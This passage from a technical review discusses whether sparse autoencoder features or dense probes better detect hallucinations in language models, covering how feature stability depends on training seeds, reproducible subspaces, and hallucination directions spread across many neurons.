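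The comparison in HalluSAE has a similar weakness. Its detector uses 13 layers, while its SAPLMA baseline uses only layer 35. Kantamneni and colleagues found that dense probes on the same model worked best at layer 20. A well-tuned logistic regression on layers 23 to 35, or on the best single layer, would show whether the gain comes from the autoencoder or from using more layers.

Most of the 113 tasks concern properties of a given text, so the study does not rule out that features are better for detecting errors in a model's own answers. Features can also help researchers notice faults in a dataset. One feature that separated AI-written from human text responded mainly to punctuation, because the AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop. The researchers later found the same difference by running a dense probe over a large body of text, but the feature had made it easier to spot.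 In hallucination research, inspecting features in this way might reveal that a probe depends on refusals or on one type of question.

### Different seeds, different features

A drawback of autoencoder features is that they can differ between training runs, whereas a trained model's neurons are fixed. Each run starts from random weights, and because the autoencoder's loss is not convex, unlike that of an L1 probe, different starting weights can lead to different solutions.

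Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much an autoencoder's features depend on its random seed. They trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed, and paired the features of two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible. A feature counted as shared if pairing by encoder vectors and pairing by decoder vectors both gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

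Two autoencoders for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their roughly 33,000 features. Two for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, shared 30%, a Jaccard similarity of 0.18. When nine autoencoders for Pythia were compared, about 35% of the features in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK autoencoders, and larger dictionaries were less stable than smaller ones. Many of the unshared features had clear automatic descriptions, so a feature that is easy to interpret may be missing after retraining.

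This matters for both hallucination studies that used Gemma Scope, because its developers told Paulo and Belrose that they had used the same random seed for every autoencoder in the collection. The collection therefore cannot be used to test whether a feature for unknown entities, or any of HalluSAE's top 100 features, would appear under another seed. Ferrando and colleagues did find similar entity features in Llama with a different set of autoencoders, which suggests that features of this general kind are not specific to one training run.

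Features recurred more often in a later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), which trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most features recurred either almost always or almost never. The 75% figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 30% and 42%, because the studies used different models and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder vectors.

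Removing stable features also damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number was meant to compensate for unstable features being active less often. Unstable features tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. If the features that predict hallucination are mostly stable, seed dependence may be a smaller problem than the averages suggest, but none of these studies tested this.

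Unstable features can still carry reproducible information as a group. Suppose one autoencoder learns three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another learns

$$\tfrac13(2,\,2,\,-1), \qquad \tfrac13(2,\,-1,\,2), \qquad \tfrac13(-1,\,2,\,2)$$

These three directions are also at right angles to one another and span the same space. But no feature in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so none would count as a match. Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in real autoencoders, where the unstable features from different runs occupied much the same subspace.

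A sparse probe's list of autoencoder features can change because L1 selection is unstable and because the features depend on the autoencoder's training seed. Two fits by Cavus and colleagues on resampled TriviaQA data shared about 64% of their neurons. Suppose a probe on ten autoencoder features were equally stable, and the autoencoder were then retrained with a new seed. If each selected feature had a 75% chance of reappearing, independently of the probe's choice, the two lists would share 10 × 0.64 × 0.75 = 4.8 features, for a Jaccard similarity of 0.32. With a 30% chance, they would share 1.9, for a similarity of 0.11. Resampling the questions while keeping the autoencoder fixed would miss the variation from retraining.

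As a partial remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built new autoencoders from the features that reappeared most often. After brief training, the new autoencoders reconstructed activations almost as well as the originals. Hallucination researchers could select features from autoencoders like these, although the features could still be correlated.

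### Directions that belong to no single unit

A probe can also work without selecting individual units. O'Neill and colleagues trained a dense probe to detect unsupported sentences using one direction in the hidden state, a weighted combination of all its dimensions. The probe transferred between two collections of news articles with little loss in performance. They also report that adding or removing the direction in a text-generating model changed how often the model hallucinated. They do not claim that the direction is unique.

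They traced the probe's score to a small number of late feed-forward blocks, which may sound like support for a small set of neurons. But their calculation uses the output of each whole block, and a block contains thousands of neurons. The output of a block along a direction v of length one is

$$v \cdot h = \sum_j z_j\,(v \cdot c_j)$$

where z_j is the activation of neuron j and c_j is its column in the down-projection. If 1,000 neurons each contribute 0.01, the total is 10, which a dense probe could detect easily. Removing any ten of the neurons would lower it by just 1%. In such a model, a sparse probe could still select ten neurons that predict hallucination reasonably well, but so could many other sets of ten, and changing any one set would barely affect the answers.

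An autoencoder might represent the probe's direction with one feature or divide it among several. Researchers could test this by comparing that direction with the decoder directions of autoencoders trained from different seeds. If one feature closely matched it in nearly every run, that feature would be a reasonable unit to study. If each run divided the direction differently, the direction itself would be a better target for detection and steering than any list of features.
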